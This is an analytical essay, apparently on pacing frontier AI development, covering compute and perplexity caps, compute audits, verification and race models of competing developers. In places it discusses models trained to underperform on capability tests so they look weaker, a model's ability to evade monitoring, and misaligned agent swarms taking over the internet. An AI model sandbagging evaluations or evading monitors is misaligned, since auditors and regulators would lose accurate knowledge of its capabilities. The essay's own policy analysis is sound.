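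The thresholds already miss important models. In December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If that is accurate, they fall below the threshold California set to identify frontier models.

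Better training methods are one reason. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁵ in eight months, and after about 27 months it would fall below the European threshold too. The estimate is uncertain, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within several years.

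Developers can also use more computing after training, for example by running a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Suppose the model in the example above writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, at about 10¹² operations a token. A billion answers would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half as many as its training took, and none of them would count towards any of the thresholds.

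Training compute is fairly easy to count, and when a developer rents its chips from another company, that company can check how much is used. The weakness of limiting compute is that the same amount of compute produces a more dangerous model each year.

### Capability scores

Regulators could measure what a model can do instead of what went into it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, using a statistical method that also underlies some school exams. In simplified form, the model's expected result on a test is

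1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Combining easy and hard tests lets the index compare models years apart, even after the newer ones have outgrown the older tests.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster growth began around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on capability would cover these gains, while a limit on training compute would miss some of them.

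The scores are harder to reproduce than a count of barrels. The choice of tests affects them, and Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. It requires at least four results per model and runs some tests itself. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal tests. This version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*, so a law would have to specify which version to use.

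A legal ceiling on capability would give developers a reason to make their models look weaker. Suppose a test has a sharpness of 0.1. A model 14 points above the test's difficulty should score about 80 percent. If its developer trained it to score 50 percent, and to underperform to the same degree on other tests, the model would look 14 points weaker, hiding a year of progress at the recent rate. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors review a company's research for signs that it taught a model to underperform.

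A regulator also has to know that a model exists. On 4 December Anthropic published data on three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, as 机器之心 reported. An index of public models would not have included it. Anthropic chose to disclose these models, but a company trying to evade a ceiling would presumably keep such models secret.

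### OpenAI's proposal to count prediction errors

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (22 November 2026), proposed a measure that developers already use internally, called loss or log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, frontier models learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

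Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. A researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a better measure than raw compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss captures those gains when they occur in pretraining.

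In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that happens later. The figures below appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and use Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
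| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at equal loss still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to them, especially if a cap led them to put all their resources into later training.

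Kaplan expects a cap to have that effect and thinks it would be dangerous. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a further worry that developers would use the time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning would then be an uncontrolled margin, as drilling was in East Texas.

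A developer can also easily inflate a model's loss without misreporting it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer lowers the probability the model gives those tokens from e⁻² to e⁻³⁰. The average loss rises by 28/1,000, or 0.028, which is the whole difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but the model is hardly less useful.

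Companies also don't yet measure the same thing. OpenAI used its own source code as the test text, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Anthropic used its own code too. Outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling, but not the levels of loss. An auditor could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text, but that would not fix the problem with reinforcement learning. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

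### What an inspector would count under the 2026 proposals

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that three kinds of pacing are worth preparing. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates make developers meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht wants governments to use all three in sequence, and worries that a government without a prepared plan would do something crude, such as shutting down a laboratory.

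| Proposal | What an inspector would count | An obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70 percent of compute for outside customers | Chip-hours spent answering customers | A friendly customer generates training data and sends it back |
| At least 25 percent for published safety research | Chip-hours, and whether the company published the results | Research that mostly makes models more capable |
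| Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | The date each model finished training and the jobs it did | Running a newer model on computers outside the records |
| Amodei's speed limit | Days between training a much better model and using it to improve the next one | Denying that the new model is much better |

The 70 and 25 percent minimums come from the AI Futures Project and leave 5 percent of a company's compute for making models more capable. The group assumes that published safety research would help capability about as much as another 5 percent of compute would. A minimum of 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause in training. To keep customers' work from feeding back into training, companies would have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customer data.

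Leicht says that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. The most developed answer so far is the system of compute accounts proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026). Companies would log every job on their chips, convert the use of different chips into a common unit, and sort the work by purpose. Every two weeks or so, each company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capability. An outside auditor would check the accounts. The random sample works like British Columbia's video review, because a company that mislabelled projects would not know which of them would be examined.

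In their example, a company without limits spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on customers. A shorter version by Larsen and Dean (2026) proposes capping capability work at 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. They don't think a year is enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

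Sorting capability research from other work is the hardest part. The two researchers admit they cannot define capability research precisely, so they count any job that benefits capability at all, even if it also helps safety. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows.

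The nine-month rule and the speed limit look simpler because an inspector counts days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. The waiting period would start when the auditor receives the hash, and would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. Changing even one value in the model changes the hash, so the developer cannot secretly substitute a better model.

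Amodei made a similar proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), recommending that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The wait is one of five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and capability thresholds that developers could pass only with matching gains in safety.

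Anthropic says it will wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait. Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

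If a company trains a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research 23 percent of the time. A 60-day wait keeps it out until its successor is ready, so the company always does its research with older models. A 14-day wait gives staff some time to find problems and lets Anthropic try out the recordkeeping that a longer wait would need, but it is unlikely to slow research much.

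The calendar also can't show whether the company broke the rule, and checking that depends on counting chip-hours. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a ban on early internal use needs verified compute accounts, because a company that cheated would run the new model on chips that nobody monitored.

Safety gates have no natural unit of measurement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgement. Risk budgets have the same problem because their risk estimates are also judgements.

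### Chips, data centres, auditors and whistleblowers

A regulator who wanted to count chip-hours could start with sales records, which show where chips first went but not necessarily where they are now. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how poor the records are. Chips could report their own location, but that would not reveal what they were computing.

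Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and grid operators know about the power they use. But electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model, and a company can spread its work over several sites.

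Measuring the speed of research inside an AI company requires access to the company. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with the access of privileged employees, backed by government enforcement, would be enough within the United States. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. According to The Straits Times, it published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Outsiders can therefore already learn something about a company's research speed, but METR has its access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

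Whistleblowers can report what is missing from the logs. The AI Futures Project says that employee interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Dean and Larsen also propose including compute accounts in financial disclosures, so that executives would be liable for false accounts. That would help with Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, but it would help less against a conspiracy that the executives didn't know about.

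Verification between hostile governments is much less advanced. Each would worry that the other had tampered with its own logs or bribed the auditors. The AI Futures Project wants devices that monitor the network connections between chips, because chips training a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips answering customers. It also suggests modifying chips so they can only run finished models. It says both need more development, and neither would find a government's secret data centre. How much such secrecy would affect a rival's willingness to slow down depends partly on what the race is for.

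### The closest thing to a barrel

Chip-hours, recorded by purpose, come closest to a countable measure of AI capability. They are physical and finite, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Inspectors can check the total in several ways, because large numbers of chips also need buildings, power and staff. Checking the purpose is more like enforcing a fishing quota, because a company could label capability research as safety work, much as Rafael labelled other fish as haddock. The auditor should therefore not work for the company or depend on it for future business.

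Chip-hours are a less reliable measure of danger. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a regulator would have to halve the allowance just as often to stop research from speeding up. A cap of 15 percent would fall to 6 percent after about eleven months, no larger than the error that Dean and Larsen expect from a good audit. It would fall faster if the company's total stock of chips grew. The cap itself might slow the fall, because researchers with fewer chips for experiments should find improvements more slowly.

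A regulator could use capability scores to decide when to lower the cap, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and enforce the cap in chip-hours. The scores would then not need to be precise enough to prove a violation. The Texas Railroad Commission similarly adjusted quotas according to market conditions but enforced them in barrels.

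## Races to deplete a pool and races for a decisive lead

Even a regulator that could count every chip-hour would have to decide how low to set the cap, and AI companies might not want a cap at all. Oil producers and fishers lost money by racing, so a well-designed limit could leave most of them richer, but AI developers may be gaining from their race, at least until something goes badly wrong.

On the two leases over one reservoir, fast pumping left oil stranded underground. A slow owner still recovered some oil, and each owner would have recovered more if both had held back. Faster AI progress, by contrast, could increase the total to be shared, because better models can do more kinds of paid work. The main danger may be a disaster that hits every developer at once, along with everyone else. The winner might also gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals could not catch up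 or resist.

| | Oil field or fishery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What haste does to the total | Less oil recovered, or more money spent on the same catch | Probably larger profits, unless a disaster ends them |
| What a slow competitor keeps | A smaller share | A smaller share, or possibly nothing |
| Who bears the damage | Mostly the producers | The developers and everyone else |
| What joint restraint does to producers' profits | Raises them | Lowers them, unless the risk of disaster is high |
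| Whether a later penalty can undo the gain from cheating | Usually | Not if the lead is decisive |

A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), ranks the outcomes of such races from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity. At first, each fisher does best by overfishing while others hold back. After enough damage, everyone ranks joint restraint at 4, because nobody profits from an empty sea. With AGI, humanity ranks joint restraint at 4, but each developer ranks it at 3 because it would still rather win alone. AI capability does not run out with use, and the race may have only one round.

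Fisheries do not reverse course as reliably as the post suggests, since governments overfished mackerel for 15 years despite annual warnings. The ranking for AGI is also open to doubt, as the post acknowledges. Winning alone is worth a 4 only if the winner can control the AGI it has built. If racing makes control unlikely, a developer might prefer to hold back as long as the others do too.

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to rush should rush as well, but if it expects the rival to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

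Whether rushing is still worthwhile depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose a world led by the government's own country is worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by its rival *v*. Rushing alone is worth 0.5. If neither rushes and the resulting world is halfway between the two, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which exceeds 0.5 if *v* is above one ninth. So rushing alone makes sense only if the government regards life under its rival as almost as bad as extinction. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do.

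### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams each choose how much care to take. Care lowers the chance of disaster but slows a team down, and the first to finish wins. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk. Information about one another's progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may get ahead by taking slightly less care. Each team chooses only once, so the model can't show whether companies that watch each other for years would hold back.

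In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Their model has two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. They published it 12 days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability *A* is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate *λ*, which can increase with the distance above the threshold. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

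Until then, firm *i* earns a yearly profit of

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *α* is greater than *β* and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, which is greater than *α* − *β*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. For each dollar of initial yearly profit, racing forever is worth

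*R* = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

to each firm. If both instead advance exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow more slowly but face no hazard, and pacing is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Suppose profits grow by 0.2 a year when both firms race, safety advances at half their top speed, and the discount rate is 0.3. Racing is then worth 1/(0.1 + *λ*) and pacing is worth 5, so the two are equal when the hazard *λ* is 10 percent a year. At any lower hazard, both firms would rather race, even if they could sign a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace. A hazard of 10 percent a year means a 63 percent chance of disaster over ten years (1 − e⁻¹), so the firms would jointly choose to run any ten-year risk up to that level.

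### What each firm does alone

The 10 percent figure compares two plans that the firms might adopt together. To find out what they do when each chooses for itself, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning. The hazard falls into one of three regions, separated by cutoffs at (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*:

- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races alone faces no more danger than in a joint race and earns at least as much.
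- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does best to race if its rival always races, but can do best to pace if its rival will pace too.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

In the example, the lower cutoff is also 10 percent. It matches the joint preference because the threat of a permanent race deters cheating only if the firms would be worse off in such a race. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself and is 20 percent if *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2.

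| Hazard a year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 8.3 | 5 | Racing |
| 5 percent | 39 percent | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 15 percent | 78 percent | 4.0 | 5 | Both |
| 25 percent | 92 percent | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

At 15 percent the firms can get stuck much as oil producers did, since both lose by racing but neither can safely stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. That 1.5 percent loss is enough to rule out slowing down. If each firm expected the other to pace, both could do so without a law.

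The firms would also need to start the pause early, because it does not remove the danger from models already above the threshold, and they have to survive until safety catches up. At a hazard of 15 percent, tied firms in the example would pause only if safety took less than about a year to catch up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 4 and 8 percent. But the firms in the model can't speed up safety research themselves, no new competitor can enter, and both firms know the true hazard. Real companies disagree about the hazard, so the cutoffs are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

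### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's unreleased models. In this version, a model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible only after a lag of *L* years. A cheat can race for *L* years before its rival notices, and it keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* even if the rival then races too.

With the example's numbers, cheating is worth

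1/*λ* − [1/*λ* − 1/(0.1 + *λ*)] × e^(−*λL*),

and the firms can keep pacing only while this is no more than 5. At a hazard of 11 percent, they can tolerate a lag of about six months. At 12 percent they can tolerate about 13 months, and at 15 percent about three years. Above 20 percent pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make the firms want restraint.

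Lags of several months already occur. For example, Anthropic had still not released its August model in December. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Their analysis probably understates the value of inspection, because an unreleased model can also cause harm or help its developer build the next one.

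This finding seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information could make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that 2016 model could use what they learned only to cut corners, while the firms in the newer model can also respond to cheating. AI companies release several models a year, so the newer model fits them better for now. If one company came within weeks of a decisive lead, the others would have little time to respond, and news of its position might make them take more risks.

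### Whose interest a limit would serve

In 1932, most East Texas operators asked the state to bring back and enforce output limits that would make them richer as a group. Oil and fishing laws mostly did make producers richer as a group, though some lost money, including small firms that lived by draining their neighbours' oil. When the laws hurt outsiders, it was often because the limits worked, as when Texas kept the price of oil high.

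An AI law might instead have to reduce the industry's profits to protect other people. Suppose each of the two firms in the example starts with a profit of $10 billion a year and the hazard is 5 percent. Racing is worth about $67 billion to each firm and pacing $50 billion, so together they gain $33 billion by racing. Suppose a disaster would also cost outsiders *H* dollars. At the same discount rate, their expected cost is *λH*/(*r* + *λ*), or a seventh of *H*. Racing then does more harm than good if *H* exceeds $233 billion, but the firms have no financial reason to take the cost to outsiders into account.

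The example leaves out customers' gains from better models, which would count in favour of racing. It also assumes that pacing is perfectly safe.

A disaster that the companies survived would create an even bigger conflict of interest. Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other people would bear most of that loss, and AI companies might be selling their models again soon after. Liability would make the companies pay for some of the damage, but no company can pay more than it is worth.

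The heads of the leading companies nonetheless endorsed pacing in September. They may believe that the hazard is high enough for pacing to benefit them too, or they may fear regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. But Sam Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. That is somewhat better evidence of concern about safety, because delaying a sale is more costly than endorsing an essay.

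Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. One test of whether pacing favours the leader is what happens to its lead. In the strategy Fudenberg and Koh study, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, and then both advance together. Amodei, by contrast, presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. A plan that preserved the current ranking would suit Anthropic better than Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, and would give its rivals more reason to refuse.

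### How lasting a lead would be

Pacing in the model depends on each firm being able to respond if the other cheats. Texas could close a well or cut its quota, and a fishery can deduct an illegal catch from next year's allowance. A developer with a decisive lead might be able to ignore both its rivals and the government meant to punish it.

Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for superintelligence to give a country a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to advance very rapidly, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. The new system would also have to stop nuclear powers from credibly threatening retaliation.

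A lead in AI models does not automatically meet either condition. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage at the frontier would become military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, logistics and alliances. A capable enough AI might eventually help with all of these, but building factories and weapons would still take time.

Leads in 2026 looked short. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, which is worth roughly 5 to 9 points on Epoch AI's capability index at the recent rate of progress. The lead among American companies had also changed hands. OpenAI started the chatbot boom with ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic was outcompeting it.

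Rivals may find it harder to catch up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. If only the leader had the near doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic, a six-month lead would grow to almost 18 months within a year, measured at the old pace of progress. But Amodei describes the same acceleration across the industry, and the lead need not grow if rivals get the same boost.

A lead of a few months can become more valuable even if everybody speeds up. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the second always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. But suppose progress accelerates so sharply that capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The leader is then 1.5 times as capable as its rival a year before *T*, and seven times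 as capable a month before *T*. Real progress would stop following this formula before *T*, but perhaps not before the gap had become decisive.

The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that no one has gained a decisive lead so far, but it cannot rule one out later. Rivals caught up partly by learning from models that the leader had released, for example through distillation, and a leader could withhold its best models. The idea of a decisive lead can make the race worse even if it is wrong because, as *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes, decision-makers only have to believe that the prize is real.

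### Whether AI is a commons problem at all

In a short online exchange, *AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, one participant compares powerful AI to overfishing but notes that a bigger catch leaves other fishers worse off, while a better model probably helps other businesses that use it, up to some critical point. Another replies that almost any coordination problem becomes a commons problem if people define the resource loosely enough. For AI, the resource would have to be something like a world without dangerous AI, and nobody can say how much of it remains or how it recovers.

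In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the room left below the safety threshold is a kind of pool, which progress uses up and safety research refills. Only the leader's progress uses it up, because the model assumes that a rival that catches up creates no extra danger, whereas in an oil field every producer's extraction reduces the pressure. The model may understate the danger from followers, since the more people have a dangerous system, the more people can misuse it or lose control of it.

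Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about a national AI project with Scher) rejects the comparison altogether. He was commenting on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which says that developers might privately agree that racing is madness but fear being the one to urge caution. Barnett replies that no developer can keep the gains from AI and leave extinction to others, because its own founders and staff would die too and their shares would be worthless. He adds that higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach many people beyond the winning company. He concludes that developers already weigh much of what society would weigh, and that they race because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits.

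Barnett is right that developers have a reason for care that the owner of a factory polluting a river lacks, because they would share in the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes that reason, but it does not always prevent a race. Between the two cutoffs, both firms know the danger and would prefer to pace, yet they can still end up racing.

Competition also makes each company count only the risk it adds. Suppose other developers already create a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a company that keeps up with them would raise it to 22 percent. Barring disaster, that company will be worth $100 billion if it keeps up and $20 billion if it falls behind. The expected value of racing is then $78 billion (78 percent of $100 billion), compared with $16 billion (80 percent of $20 billion) for holding back. If several companies each choose to race, they can together create a risk that none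 would have chosen alone.

The claim that developers already weigh much of the harm is weaker still. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. The 5,567 people whom LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July would bear $56 billion of that, less than a millionth. Companies don't capture all the benefits of AI either, but they probably capture much more than a millionth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. If AI companies keep anything like that share, the balance between benefit and danger looks much better to them than to the public.

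If developers disagreed only about the facts, they would have little reason to want rules that bind everyone. Amodei's request for industry-wide limits is therefore some evidence against Barnett's view, though a company that thought its rivals were underestimating the danger would ask for the same thing. Barnett's point still matters for policy, because a developer that believes the hazard is low won't want an agreement, however well inspectors could enforce it. Evidence about the danger may therefore change its behaviour as much as inspection would.

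Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes nearly the opposite view to Barnett's. The paper lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy:

- Several independent actors are involved.
- Each one's choice can harm the others.
- Each gains by defecting, whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if everyone cooperated.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

Dasdan rates the strength of these conditions in a "Tragedy Index" and concludes that transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan also compares AI with cases where arms control succeeded and finds the conditions for AI less favorable in eight ways. For instance, the same AI has civilian and military uses, inspectors can't easily verify limits, and new developers can enter cheaply.

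The obstacles in the comparison are real, but "orders of magnitude" is too strong. Difficulty has no natural unit, so the result depends on how the author scores and combines the conditions. Entry is also less open than the paper suggests, because a newcomer needs so many advanced chips. The paper's main real-world test is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries already fighting each other have much less reason to cooperate than rival companies or governments at peace.

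Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not always meet Dasdan's conditions either. In the example, if the hazard is below 10 percent, the firms are not better off when both cooperate. If it is above 10 percent and each firm can see what the other is doing, defecting does not pay against a rival that will pace but would respond to defection. The firms fall into Dasdan's trap when both would gain by pacing but can hide their progress for too long, which means more than about six months at a hazard of 11 percent.
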